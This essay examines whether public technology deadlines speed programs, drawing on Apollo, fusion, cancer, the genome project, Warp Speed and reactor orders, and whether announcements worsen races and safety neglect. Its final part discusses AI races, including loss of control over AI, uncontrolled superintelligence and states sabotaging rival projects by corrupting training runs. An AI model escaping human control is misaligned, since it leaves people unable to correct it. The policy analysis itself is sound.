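# Public Technology Deadlines: Do They Speed Up Programs, and Do They Worsen Races?

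## What counts as a public deadline, and how its effect could be measured

A public deadline is a date that a political leader or a law announces for reaching a stated technical result. The best-known example is from May 25, 1961, when President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to support a crewed Moon landing by the end of the 1960s. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface on July 20, 1969. Since then, American presidents, lawmakers and agencies have set dates for developing fusion power, reducing cancer deaths, sequencing the human genome and building new nuclear reactors. Governments now also announce national goals for artificial intelligence (AI).

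People disagree about whether announcing a date changes when the result arrives, and about whether it intensifies competition between countries or companies and reduces safety. A deadline can have either effect without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A health agency that promises to halve a death rate might get there sooner even if it has no rival. A president who promises a new weapon in five years might frighten another country into doubling its budget while his own engineers carry on as before.

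### The parts of a public deadline

A public deadline requires a commitment by a leader or a law, a result that an outsider could check, and a date. Kennedy's speech, which appears in NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, had all three. He told a joint session of Congress that the goal was "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth", which left little room for argument about whether it had happened, and he set the limit at "before this decade is out".

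An internal plan is not a public deadline, because the agency can move its dates without breaking a promise to anyone. NASA's *Long Range Plan* (1959) put a crewed flight to the Moon under the heading "Beyond 1970", and hardly anyone outside the government would have noticed if that had changed. Internal dates can also be tighter than public ones. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, NASA's original estimates during the 1961 planning put the landing in 1967, so Kennedy's public deadline left about two years to spare.

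A public deadline is a declaration with both a date and a testable result. Declarations are public national goals, such as "lead the world in AI", and they need not have either. Budget requests and forecasts are not declarations. A budget request commits a government to spending but not to a result, and a forecaster estimates when something will probably happen but has no duty to make it happen. *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (Nixon, 1971) is a declaration with neither a date nor a testable result. In it, Nixon pledged the full weight of the presidency to the campaign against cancer, but he also said that the progress of biomedical research "cannot be predicted with confidence", and he gave no year for a cure.

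Real cases do not always fit the definition neatly. The U.S. *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980* made it a national goal to operate a fusion demonstration plant "at the turn of the twenty-first century". That date is a little vague, though President Carter, in his *Statement on Signing H.R. 6308 Into Law* (1980), read it as "by the year 2000". President Trump's May 2025 order, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025), told the energy secretary to approve at least three test reactors "with the goal of achieving criticality", a self-sustaining chain reaction, in each by July 4, 2026. A goal is less binding than a duty, but this one still counts as a public deadline because anyone could check on July 5 whether three reactors had gone critical.

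### Why meeting the date does not show a speed-up

Suppose engineers expect a machine to work in year 12 of a program. A minister promises it by year 10, and it works in year 9. The promise was kept, and the minister will call it a success, but that doesn't show how much time the promise saved.

Three dates are in play. Call the baseline schedule *B*: the year in which the result would have come had nobody announced a date. Call the promised date *D* and the actual date *A*. Then:

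- speed-up = *B* − *A*
- margin against the promise = *D* − *A*

In the example, the margin is one year and the speed-up is three. The speed-up does not depend on *D*, but it does depend on *B*, which nobody can observe. The three-year figure is correct only if the engineers' estimate of *B* was, and the minister's record would be the same either way. If the engineers padded their estimate and the machine would have worked in year 9 anyway, the promise saved no time. If they were too hopeful and the true baseline was year 15, it saved six years.

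A missed deadline is just as hard to interpret. If the machine had worked in year 11, the minister would have broken the promise, but the machine would still have worked a year earlier than the engineers estimated.

Apollo is unusual in having a baseline that officials wrote down before Kennedy set the deadline. Five months before his speech, a panel led by the chemist Donald Hornig told President Eisenhower that a Moon landing "can only be achieved about 1975", after a further $26 billion to $38 billion (President's Science Advisory Committee, *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Man-in-Space*, 1960). The panel had NASA's full cooperation. The 1969 landing came about six years ahead of the panel's estimate.

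That is a much better baseline than most programs have, but it is still shaky. The panel itself called its projections beyond 1970 "only crude estimates". Its cost analysis assumed that Nova, a giant rocket for flying directly to the Moon, would follow the smaller Saturn by seven years and take just as long to develop. NASA never built Nova. If the gap were five years instead of seven, the landing date would presumably be a couple of years earlier, and the estimated speed-up would shrink accordingly. Like any baseline schedule, the 1975 date is also partly a guess about politics, because it assumes that somebody would have paid for the landing. Eisenhower reportedly said that he was not willing to "hock his jewels" to send men to the Moon. Perhaps the right baseline for Apollo is a landing later than 1975, or no landing at all.

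### Four traps in the record

The most common problem in measuring a deadline's effect is having no baseline schedule. For the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read out human DNA, the only early estimate was the plan itself. The NIH and Department of Energy's *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990) projected spending of about $200 million a year for about 15 years, which gives the promised date of 2005. NHGRI, the US genome institute, announced in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) that the work had finished two and a half years ahead of schedule. That schedule already assumed a funded, coordinated project, so it can't be used to estimate when scientists would have finished without one. The test reactors raise a similar problem. The Department of Energy (2026) counted four reactors critical by July 4 against a goal of three, and Kincer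 and Houghtalen (2026), writing for the energy policy group ClearPath, concluded that the goal "turned out to be conservative". Exceeding the goal shows that the target was loose, but not when the companies would have got there on their own.

Funding that arrives with a deadline also makes the deadline's own effect hard to isolate. In the same speech, Kennedy asked for $531 million for the next fiscal year and an estimated $7 billion to $9 billion more over five years. He also proposed developing liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters side by side until it was clear which was better. This is typical of a crash program, which spends more to finish sooner, mainly by doing in parallel what engineers normally do in sequence. NASA's planners had already written in 1959 that more funding would bring faster progress. So even if Apollo did gain six years, we can't attribute all six to the deadline.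 Some of the gain may also come from readiness, meaning how well people already understand the underlying science and engineering when a leader sets the goal.

Separating the effect of a date from the effect of money would ideally mean running the same program twice, once with the money and no date and once with the date and no money. The historical cases are only rough substitutes. Nixon's cancer campaign got an extra $100 million but no date. The fusion law set a date, and Congress found that meeting it would require doubling funding within seven years, but the law left the actual sums to later annual acts. Cancer research, fusion and Moon rockets differ in so many ways that comparing them can only suggest an answer.

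A program can also narrow its goal, reaching an easier result on time and counting it as the promised one. This makes the deadline's effect hard to measure because the baseline belongs to one result and the finish to another. The Human Genome Project Information Archive's *U.S. Human Genome Project Research Goals* lists the complete sequence of human DNA as one of the project's primary goals. The working target on the same page is 95 percent of the gene-containing part, and the project delivered 99 percent of that part. The institute openly described fewer than 400 remaining gaps, which seemed to hold very few genes and which the technology of 2003 could not read reliably. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, filled in the last 8 percent for every chromosome except Y. The project was therefore early by its working target but 17 years late by the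 goal of a complete sequence.

Cancer gives a starker example of how much the choice of target matters. In *The Next Fifteen Years* (1986), DeVita, then director of the National Cancer Institute, wrote that the institute meant to halve the 1980 cancer death rate by 2000. The age-adjusted rate fell by only about 4 percent, from 207.9 deaths per 100,000 people in 1980 to 199.6 in 2000, according to the CDC's *Health, United States, 2016*. But the government also had a milder cancer target for 2000 under Healthy People 2000, a federal program of health objectives, and officials reviewing the program reported that the country had reached it in 1995. Their rates are on a different scale from the CDC's, so the two sets of numbers cannot be compared directly. Still, someone who heard only that the United States had met its cancer target for 2000 five years early would have been misled about progress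 toward halving the death rate.

The last trap is that successful programs are better remembered than failed ones. *The Science of Moonshots*, from the Federation of American Scientists, names the few programs that usually come to mind as past moonshots: Apollo, the wartime Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb, and the genome project. It compares them with the Human Brain Project, which aimed to simulate an entire human brain on a computer and ended in 2023, after ten years and €1 billion, without doing so. Far fewer people could name it. If three of ten programs with announced dates finish on time, and the public remembers only those three, deadlines appear never to fail. Notorious failures can also distort the picture. The war on cancer is famous because it disappointed, while programs that finish a year or two late and then work get little attention.

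The 2017 essay *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists what measuring a program's effect would require: a careful picture of the world without the program, measures of the outcomes that matter, and a causal link from the spending to those outcomes. It concludes that researchers are short of all three, and that moonshots look more like unique events than members of a class. If that is right, a larger study that averaged across programs would not help much. It is better to examine each program separately, asking what people expected before the announcement, what money came with it, whether the result stayed the same, and who was left out of the account.

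### Race, competitive pressure and safety neglect

The dispute about rivalry depends on the meaning of "race", a word politicians use loosely. Here it means a contest in which each side gains by finishing first and speeds up because of what it believes the other is doing. Two countries that build the same machine in the same decade are not racing unless each adjusts its schedule in response to the other. Because those responses depend on belief, a country can race hard against a rival program that is barely moving.

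Competitive pressure is what a developer or state expects to lose if it slows down while a rival does not. Hornig's panel described a clear example in 1960. American boosters had barely enough thrust to put a man in orbit, which made it hard to give the mission a good chance of success while keeping the astronaut adequately safe. The panel found that the main reason for keeping to the schedule anyway was the political desire to be first, "or at least to be a close second".

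Before Kennedy had promised anything, the panel's report opened by saying that the country had been "plunged into a race for the conquest of outer space". When he did make his promise, he conceded the Soviet Union a lead of many months in large rocket engines and then said that "this is not merely a race". To show that his deadline worsened the space race, one therefore has to identify something that changed after May 1961. This also requires a baseline for rivals, meaning what they would have spent, built and tested without the announcement. A rival's baseline is, if anything, harder to establish than the program's own, because governments seldom reveal their plans to competitors.

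Safety neglect means cutting or skipping testing, review or protective work in order to finish sooner, such as dropping a test flight to hold a date. An agency that hires more reviewers and completes the same review in half the time has not neglected safety. Trump's reactor order directed officials to "significantly expedite" reviews and to create exemptions from environmental review where appropriate. Whether that amounts to neglect depends on what the reviewers stopped checking, which can't be determined from the order's wording.

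### The cases

Most of the evidence comes from six American promises with set dates. Two of them, on cancer and the genome, are borderline cases under the definition because an agency set the date, not a president or a statute. One of the six is still open, an executive order that calls for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement* (2025). In October 2026, NASA said that changes to Artemis, its lunar program, had improved the odds, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026). Deal's *NASA Shares Plans to Accelerate Artemis, Return to Moon* (2026) gave an update on the faster schedule in November.

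| Who promised | When | What | By when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President Kennedy | May 1961 | Land a man on the Moon and return him safely | End of the 1960s | Met: landing in July 1969 |
| Congress and President Carter | October 1980 | Operate a magnetic fusion demonstration plant | 2000 | Missed: no such plant |
| National Cancer Institute | 1986 | Halve the 1980 cancer death rate | 2000 | Missed: down about 4 percent |
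| NIH and Department of Energy | 1990 | Sequence the human genome | 2005 | Declared complete in April 2003, with gaps |
| President Trump | May 2025 | Bring three test reactors to criticality | July 4, 2026 | Met: four reactors |
| President Trump | December 2025 | Return Americans to the Moon | 2028 | Pending |

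## Does the date speed a program, or do money and readiness?

Mission advocates, who want governments to announce more goals with dates, mostly agree with skeptics about the history. Both accept that Apollo succeeded and that the campaign against cancer disappointed, but they disagree about why. Advocates think an announced date speeds up a program, partly by bringing in money that would not otherwise have come. Skeptics think that such dates do little, that money and readiness set the pace, and that leaders get credit for dates they announced when the science was nearly ready anyway.

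### The case for announcing a date

The economist Mariana Mazzucato gives the fullest version of the advocates' case in *Mission Economy* (2021). She wants governments to organize policy around missions, meaning bold goals with a measurable result and a time limit, and Apollo is her model. In her account, NASA officials decided what had to happen and then worked out the cost, whereas a ministry usually starts with a sum and asks what it can afford. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious and holds that successful moonshots have "a clear what and a clear how", so a target with a date also needs a believable route to it.

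Advocates expect a date to matter most in budget fights. Legislatures approve money annually, and they can trim an undated research program without visible harm. With a date, the program's supporters can say exactly what harm a cut would do, such as delaying by two years a landing that the president promised. A date also implies that the effort will end. In *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, a study of the US COVID-19 vaccine program, D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues point out that regulators and managers accept exceptions to normal procedure more readily when they expect them to be temporary.

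A date can also end technical arguments. If engineers are split between a design that would take four years and a better one that would take seven, a five-year deadline settles the choice in favor of the first. Vaccine planners faced a similar choice in 2020. They targeted only the original strain instead of aiming for a vaccine that would still work after the virus mutated. D’Souza and colleagues think the harder target could have delayed the first doses or made the effort fail.

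Suppliers benefit for a similar reason. A company that makes glass vials will build a new production line sooner if it knows when the orders will come. In June 2020, months before any vaccine had passed its trials, the government paid the glassmaker Corning $204 million for capacity to make another 164 million vials a year. The payment probably did more than the date here, but Corning knew from the date when the vials had to be ready.

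The psychology behind these claims is goal-setting theory. *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), by Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, summarizes 35 years of research covering more than 100 tasks and over 40,000 participants. People with a specific, hard goal consistently did better than people told to do their best. In a 1975 field study, log-truck drivers were loading their trucks to about 60 percent of the legal weight. Researchers gave them a target of 94 percent, and the loads rose to about 90 percent. The company estimated that it would otherwise have needed a quarter of a million dollars' worth of extra trucks to haul the same logs, so in this case a goal did substitute for money.

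But the drivers already knew how to load a truck. Locke and Latham found that the effect shrinks as tasks become more complex. When people don't yet know how to do a task, a hard target can make them do worse than "do your best", because they scramble for results when they should be working out a method. This resembles the skeptics' point about readiness, but for individuals. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment on a national program, so applying these findings to rocket engineers relies on analogy.

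The argument that a public promise binds the leader who makes it comes from the study of international crises. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), the political scientist James Fearon modeled a confrontation between two states in which either leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Each public escalation raises the penalty for backing down, because people at home punish a leader who makes a threat and then retreats. Fearon called these penalties audience costs. A leader who faces a larger penalty is less likely to retreat, and the opponent knows it. Applied to technology, the idea is that a president who has promised a result by a certain year will fight for the program's budget, because he would be blamed if it failed.

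An important weakness of the analogy is that a crisis usually lasts weeks or months, so the leader who made the threat is still in office when it fails, while a president who promises a result in twenty years will have left by then. Even for crises, the evidence is mixed. Michael Tomz's *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (2007) used survey experiments and found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who had stayed out altogether. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard's *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) examined real crises and found that leaders rarely make threats so clear that they can't get out of them. Leaders presumably leave themselves a way out of deadlines too, when they can.

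### How a crash program buys time

In a crash program, engineers can do many things at once if someone will pay for the failures. In a made-up case, a machine has four possible designs. Each costs $1 billion and takes one year to develop, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of working. The government can try them one at a time, stopping at the first success, or fund all four together.

| | One at a time | All four at once |
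|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one works | 76 percent | 76 percent |
| Average spending | $2.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Average wait, if one works | 2.1 years | 1 year |

The chance of success is the same in both columns, about 0.76 (1 − 0.7⁴), because the order of the attempts doesn't affect it. The parallel program spends $1.5 billion more on average and gets its machine about a year sooner. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of a year. D’Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the pandemic was costing the United States $26 billion a day, which would justify almost any spending that brought a vaccine forward. If a year's delay cost only $500 million, it would be better to make the attempts one at a time. The table also leaves out what the slower program learns as it goes, which might give its third attempt a better chance than its first.

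Vaccines that use the same technology tend to fail together, because the technology may not work against the disease. D'Souza and colleagues report a model of 20 candidate vaccines from 2020 in which the four most likely to succeed each had a 28.8 percent chance. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 74.3 percent, but three of the four used the same technology, which lowered it to 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with a candidate that used a different technology raised it to 65.8 percent, even though the replacement had only a 21.6 percent chance of success. A planner in a hurry should therefore sometimes fund a less promising candidate because it uses a different technology.

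The other way to save time with money is to overlap stages. Suppose testing a vaccine takes nine months and building the factory takes six. If construction waits for the test results, the first doses come after fifteen months. If it starts on the first day, they come after nine. But suppose the vaccine has a 30 percent chance of working, and the factory costs $500 million and can't make anything else. Then the government wastes $350 million on average to save six months.

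In this arithmetic, money shortens the schedule, and it would do so by the same amount without an announced deadline. A date could still matter indirectly, by persuading officials that finishing a year sooner is worth paying for. If that is how deadlines work, a date without money can do very little, because the program can't afford the faster schedule.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get COVID-19 vaccines to Americans quickly. *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a June 2020 fact sheet from the Department of Health and Human Services, set the target at 300 million doses delivered by January 2021. D'Souza and colleagues, who interviewed Robert Kadlec, one of the program's designers, report that it was modeled on the Manhattan Project, which had pursued three methods of enriching uranium at the same time.

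Officials narrowed more than 100 vaccine candidates to 14, then backed six, two from each of three technologies. One of the three, messenger RNA, gives the body's cells instructions to make a piece of the virus, and regulators had never licensed a vaccine that used it. The government also paid for large-scale manufacturing while trials were still running, and HHS argued that this "increases the financial risk, but not the product risk". *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the GAO, broadly supports this claim. Some companies ran animal studies alongside human trials or combined trial phases, but all gathered early safety data from small groups before starting large trials.

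The Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine took far less time to develop than the ten years or more that new vaccines usually take. The Food and Drug Administration authorized it on December 11, 2020, and the first Americans outside the trials got it three days later.

The program missed the 300 million target, however. GAO reported that companies had released 63.7 million doses by January 31, 2021, about a fifth of the number in the June fact sheet. The total passed 300 million in the last week of April, about three months late. Reuters' *U.S. administers 228.7 million doses of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021) gives 290.7 million delivered by April 25, and CDC's *COVID-19 Vaccinations in the United States* (2021) shows 312.5 million by May 1. Manufacturing was the main problem. There were too few factories, specialist staff were scarce, and one manufacturer waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that had taken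 a week before the pandemic.

When officials announced the target, they stressed that they could not guarantee a vaccine by then, as FDAnews' *Administration Pledges 300 Million Vaccine Doses Through Operation Warp Speed* reported. By July the promise to Congress, in CDC's *Operation Warp Speed*, was "up to" 300 million doses in "early 2021". In the December version of the fact sheet, HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, only the "initial doses" had to be ready by January. The program easily met this narrower goal, which later accounts often give as the original one. The change was fairly harmless, since the first doses mattered enormously and the rest followed soon after.

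Estimates of the cost vary because they count different things. D'Souza and colleagues give $18 billion as the usual official figure, and note that Kadlec and another official, Paul Mango, put the cost at $26 billion to $30 billion. GAO counted about $13 billion in obligations by the end of 2020. The Congressional Research Service (2022) found about $29 billion committed to vaccine development, manufacturing and purchasing by January 2022, a year after the Trump administration handed the program over.

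The analysts who praise the program give the date little of the credit. D'Souza and colleagues name five features that helped it succeed: very large funding, several approaches at once, a willingness to back long shots, a mix of payments for effort and payments for results, and strong leadership. They call the funding "perhaps the single key feature" because the others depend on it. Their explanation of the payments shows why. Suppose two companies each need $1 billion to develop a vaccine, and one has a 50 percent chance of success while the other has 10 percent. A government that pays only for success has to offer $10 billion to attract the second company, and it has to offer the first the same, so it expects to pay $6 billion. Covering both companies' costs up front would take $2 billion. Promising a later reward can therefore be a much more expensive way to get speed than paying up front.

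Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*, give a similar list: shared leadership, coordination between agencies and companies, spare private capacity, guaranteed purchases and backup options. They treat an urgent and specific goal as a condition for starting such a program rather than as one of the mechanisms that make it fast.

These lists don't show that the date did nothing, because neither study was designed to test its effect. To compare Warp Speed with earlier missions, D'Souza and colleagues asked an AI chatbot for large US government projects with deadlines. Every mission in their comparison therefore had one, so having a deadline can't explain why some did better than others.

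The timeline also makes it hard to credit the announcement with speeding up the vaccines. Moderna began its first human trial on March 16, 2020, two months before Warp Speed existed. Pfizer joined only through a contract to sell doses (Congressional Research Service, *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials*, 2021) and took no federal money for development. That contract, worth up to $1.95 billion, guaranteed Pfizer a buyer, but the company was about to start its final trial anyway. Warp Speed probably did more to increase the supply of doses than to speed up the first one.

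Above all, the pandemic itself made the work urgent, and the companies would very likely have hurried even if the government had named no month. The US Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most civilian research for the military in the Second World War, spent over $536 million on more than 2,500 contracts (Gross and Sampat, 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*). It helped to produce radar and mass-produced penicillin within five years. President Roosevelt never promised the public either one by a date, and much of the work was secret. A program with enough money and the urgency of a war can evidently move quickly without a public deadline. A date might matter more in peacetime, when nothing else makes people hurry, but both of these programs ran during emergencies, so they can't settle that.

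### What a date cannot supply

Skeptics start from a question the economist Richard Nelson asked in *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977): why could a country that put men on the Moon not fix its poor neighborhoods? Nelson thought the usual answer, a lack of will or money, was incomplete. The Moon landing was hard, but engineers understood what a solution would look like, and the people it affected did not have to agree about much. Nobody knew how to run a school that reliably taught poor children well, and people disagreed about what a good school was for. More money and determination would not have created the missing knowledge on demand.

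Daniel Sarewitz and Nelson turned this into a test in *Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (2008). They held that research is likely to solve a social problem when:

1. the technology itself largely contains the link between cause and effect, so that it works without much depending on who uses it or where;
2. people can judge its effects by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial;
3. the research improves a standardized technical core that already exists.

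A vaccine fits all three rules well. It works in much the same way in any clinic, a trial can count who gets sick, and in 2020 researchers were adapting methods they had studied for years. NASA and the Defense Department rate technology readiness on a nine-point scale, where 1 is basic research and 9 is a product in normal use. D'Souza and colleagues put messenger RNA vaccines at about 6 or 7, and Robertson and Wu would want at least a 5 before anyone tried the Warp Speed approach. Teaching children to read fails the first rule, because the results depend so much on the teacher, the child and the home.

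During the Second World War, a US commission developed a licensed flu vaccine in under two years, building on research from the 1930s. Crash programs for anthrax and other less familiar germs failed in the same decade because scientists did not understand those germs well enough. D'Souza and colleagues write that such programs "can consolidate and apply new science, but they rarely generate it".

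The Human Brain Project is the skeptics' best modern example. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a detailed computer model of the human brain could be built within ten years. The European Union made the idea a flagship research program, which began in 2013. The Federation of American Scientists gives its cost as €1 billion, but that was the planned budget. *Nature*'s 2023 retrospective, *Europe Spent €600 Million to Recreate the Human Brain in a Computer*, gives a lower figure. The project produced useful brain maps and software, but no simulation of the human brain.

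Many neuroscientists had predicted this. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticizing the project's aims and management, and a reorganization the next year took control away from Markram. The project badly fails Sarewitz and Nelson's second and third rules, because nobody had simulated even a small mammal's brain in a way that other scientists accepted, and there was no agreed test of a successful simulation. The ten-year promise was not strictly a public deadline, since it came from a scientist and not from a political leader or a law. The project had both a date and money, and neither helped, so it is evidence about readiness more than about dates.

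Readiness is easier to see afterward than in advance, though. The Federation of American Scientists says the brain project failed because the technology did not exist, but it also says the technology for the Human Genome Project did not exist when that project began. Critics attacked both projects on similar grounds. A skeptic has to explain why one succeeded without using its success as proof that it was ready. One plausible answer is that in 1990 scientists could already read DNA, though slowly and expensively, and it was easy to tell whether a new machine did it faster. The brain project had no comparable starting method or measure of progress. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules would have distinguished the two projects at the start, but only for someone who applied them carefully and wasn't hoping for a particular answer.

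Skeptics also distrust the dates themselves. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy, people's habit of predicting how long a task will take by imagining it going to plan and ignoring how long similar tasks took. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even their worst-case estimates averaged only 49 days.

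Large projects do no better. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that 8.5 percent of projects in a database of more than 16,000 met both their budget and their schedule. Flyvbjerg blames this partly on optimism and partly on dishonesty, because some planners know that their estimate is too low and that an honest one might stop the project. This is a serious problem for the argument about budget coalitions, because if a date is meant to keep legislators' support, planners will be tempted to choose the one legislators want to hear.

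The same research also weakens the skeptics' case, though they tend to overlook this. Baseline schedules usually come from the same optimistic experts, so the true speed-up is probably larger than it looks. The planning fallacy also makes it more impressive when a program meets its date, as well as unsurprising when one is late.

### What each view predicts

Warp Speed, like Apollo, had a date, money and fairly mature technology, so it fits both the view that dates speed programs and the view that money and readiness do. The two views imply different outcomes for programs that had only some of these.

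| Program | Advocates expect | Skeptics expect |
|---|---|---|
| Date, little money | The promise draws in money, because the leader can't afford to fail. Even if it doesn't, the program saves some time by dropping side projects and settling arguments. | The money never comes. The date slips, or officials narrow the goal. |
| Money, no date | Spending spreads over many projects, arguments drag on, and the budget sags when attention moves elsewhere. | Progress speeds up where the engineering base exists. Elsewhere the money produces knowledge and trained people, but not the promised result. |

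The National Institutes of Health received more money without a public deadline when its budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. According to the essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the larger budget drew in more researchers, but funding then went flat and the success rate of grant applications fell from 30 percent to 12 percent. Many young scientists got stuck in low-paid temporary jobs, and people competing this hard, according to the essay, tend to propose safe research. But the money also built up the institutes' capacity for genetics. Advocates of deadlines can cite the slump, though skeptics can reply that a deadline might not have prevented it, since NASA's budget fell even more steeply once Apollo was over.

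To argue that a date announced without money led to funding, advocates need to show that the budget rose after the announcement and because of it, and that it stayed up after the leader who made the promise left office. If the budget was already rising, the date may only have reflected an earlier decision. The best evidence that a date can work on its own would be a program that delivered what was promised well ahead of its baseline schedule without a budget increase.

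## Do public goals worsen races, or only describe them?

A public promise may also change what foreign governments do. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh treated talk of an AI race as a hazard separate from those of an actual race. They worried that racing would lead developers to cut corners on safety and would raise the risk of conflict. They also conceded that the talk partly reflected real changes in strategy, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI. So it is hard to tell whether a leader who declares a race is starting one or describing one that already exists.

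### How an announcement could make a race worse

One worry is that announcing a goal raises the stakes of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology executives promoting a race with China in newspaper ads, white papers and congressional hearings. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in an open letter that the United States had to win. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats the competition as having one finish line and one winner. If leaders on one side say the winner will take everything, leaders on the other have more reason to fear losing.

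Writers in Lawfare think this picture is wrong, because AI has no finish line and rivals quickly copy what the leader learns. If they are right, a lead is worth less than the speeches suggest. But a government that believes the speeches will still race for the larger prize they describe.

A rival also learns from an announcement what a program is for. Satellite photos can show a data center, but not whether it serves ordinary customers or trains a system meant to dominate other countries. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to build AI as capable as humans. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that China would act before such a project finished. (Wang also wrote the open letter.) China would face a rival with overwhelming power if the project succeeded, and a threat from an uncontrolled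 superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, if it went wrong. It would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, first by quietly corrupting training runs and, as a last resort, by striking data centers.

Hendrycks and his co-authors call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they think it could deter reckless projects much as nuclear weapons deter attack. They also note that satellites would spot a huge desert facility whatever anyone said about it. Public statements still matter in their scheme because they want rivals to distinguish dangerous projects from data centers that run consumer services. A president who announces a bid for dominance tells the rival that the project is dangerous. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, a publicly announced copy could not be secret.

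A mistaken belief can start a race. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Chinese policy puts long-term development first and that American companies are the ones pursuing superintelligence. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he warned that the story of a race for decisive advantage could become self-fulfilling. The United States might hurry to beat a Chinese program that barely exists, and China might then start one.

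Slowing down after promising to win can also humiliate a leader. This is Fearon's audience cost, applied to a retreat from a technology program instead of a military threat.

### Two pictures of the contest

How much these effects matter depends on the kind of contest. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both would race even if neither announced a goal. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it fears the other will. Their reason is that a race could bring war, loss of control over the AI, or a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma and argue that when one side races,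 its opponents become more likely to race.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with made-up payoffs. If both states hold back, each gets 10. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Then:

- holding back is worth 10*p*
- racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*

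Holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, so even a fairly suspicious state should hold back. If the state's leader has promised to win and would lose 3.5 in standing at home by holding back, the threshold rises to (1 + 3.5)/9, or 1/2. The rival can work this out too, so it becomes less confident that the state will hold back and more inclined to race.

The penalty for abandoning a public goal may be small, however. Katzke and Futerman describe a public promise to cooperate as a fairly weak commitment, because no realistic penalty for breaking it would matter as much as a state's survival. By the same reasoning, embarrassment alone is unlikely to keep a president in a race that he thinks will destroy his country. If so, an announcement would matter mostly for its effect on what the rival believes.

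### How a narrow lead erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of safety in a technology race. The model describes AI developers, but it also fits other contests in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's technology works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

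Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. The follower can let the leader win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can overtake, but to do that it must set its own safety slightly below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth about *s* − Δ. Overtaking pays if

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

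The leader can therefore be as safe as Δ/*e* without tempting the follower to overtake. It has no reason to be less safe than that, because its own payoff from winning is *s*. Safety can't exceed 1, so

leader's safety = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give this result. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 0.8. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 0.6. The follower then gets 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by conceding. To win, it would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. The leader takes full precautions only when the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

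An announcement could move several of these terms, and not all in the same direction.

| Term | How an announcement could move it | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity | Leaders describe the rival's victory as a catastrophe | Falls |
| Lead | The promise brings the leader more money | Rises |
| Lead | The promise frightens the follower into spending more | Falls |
| Number of teams | Other countries or companies decide to enter | Usually falls |
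| Information | The promise reveals how far along the program is | Falls if the teams turn out to be close, rises if they are far apart |

Suppose an announced program doubles the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.4, but the speeches promoting it also double enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety stays at 0.4 despite the money spent on the program.

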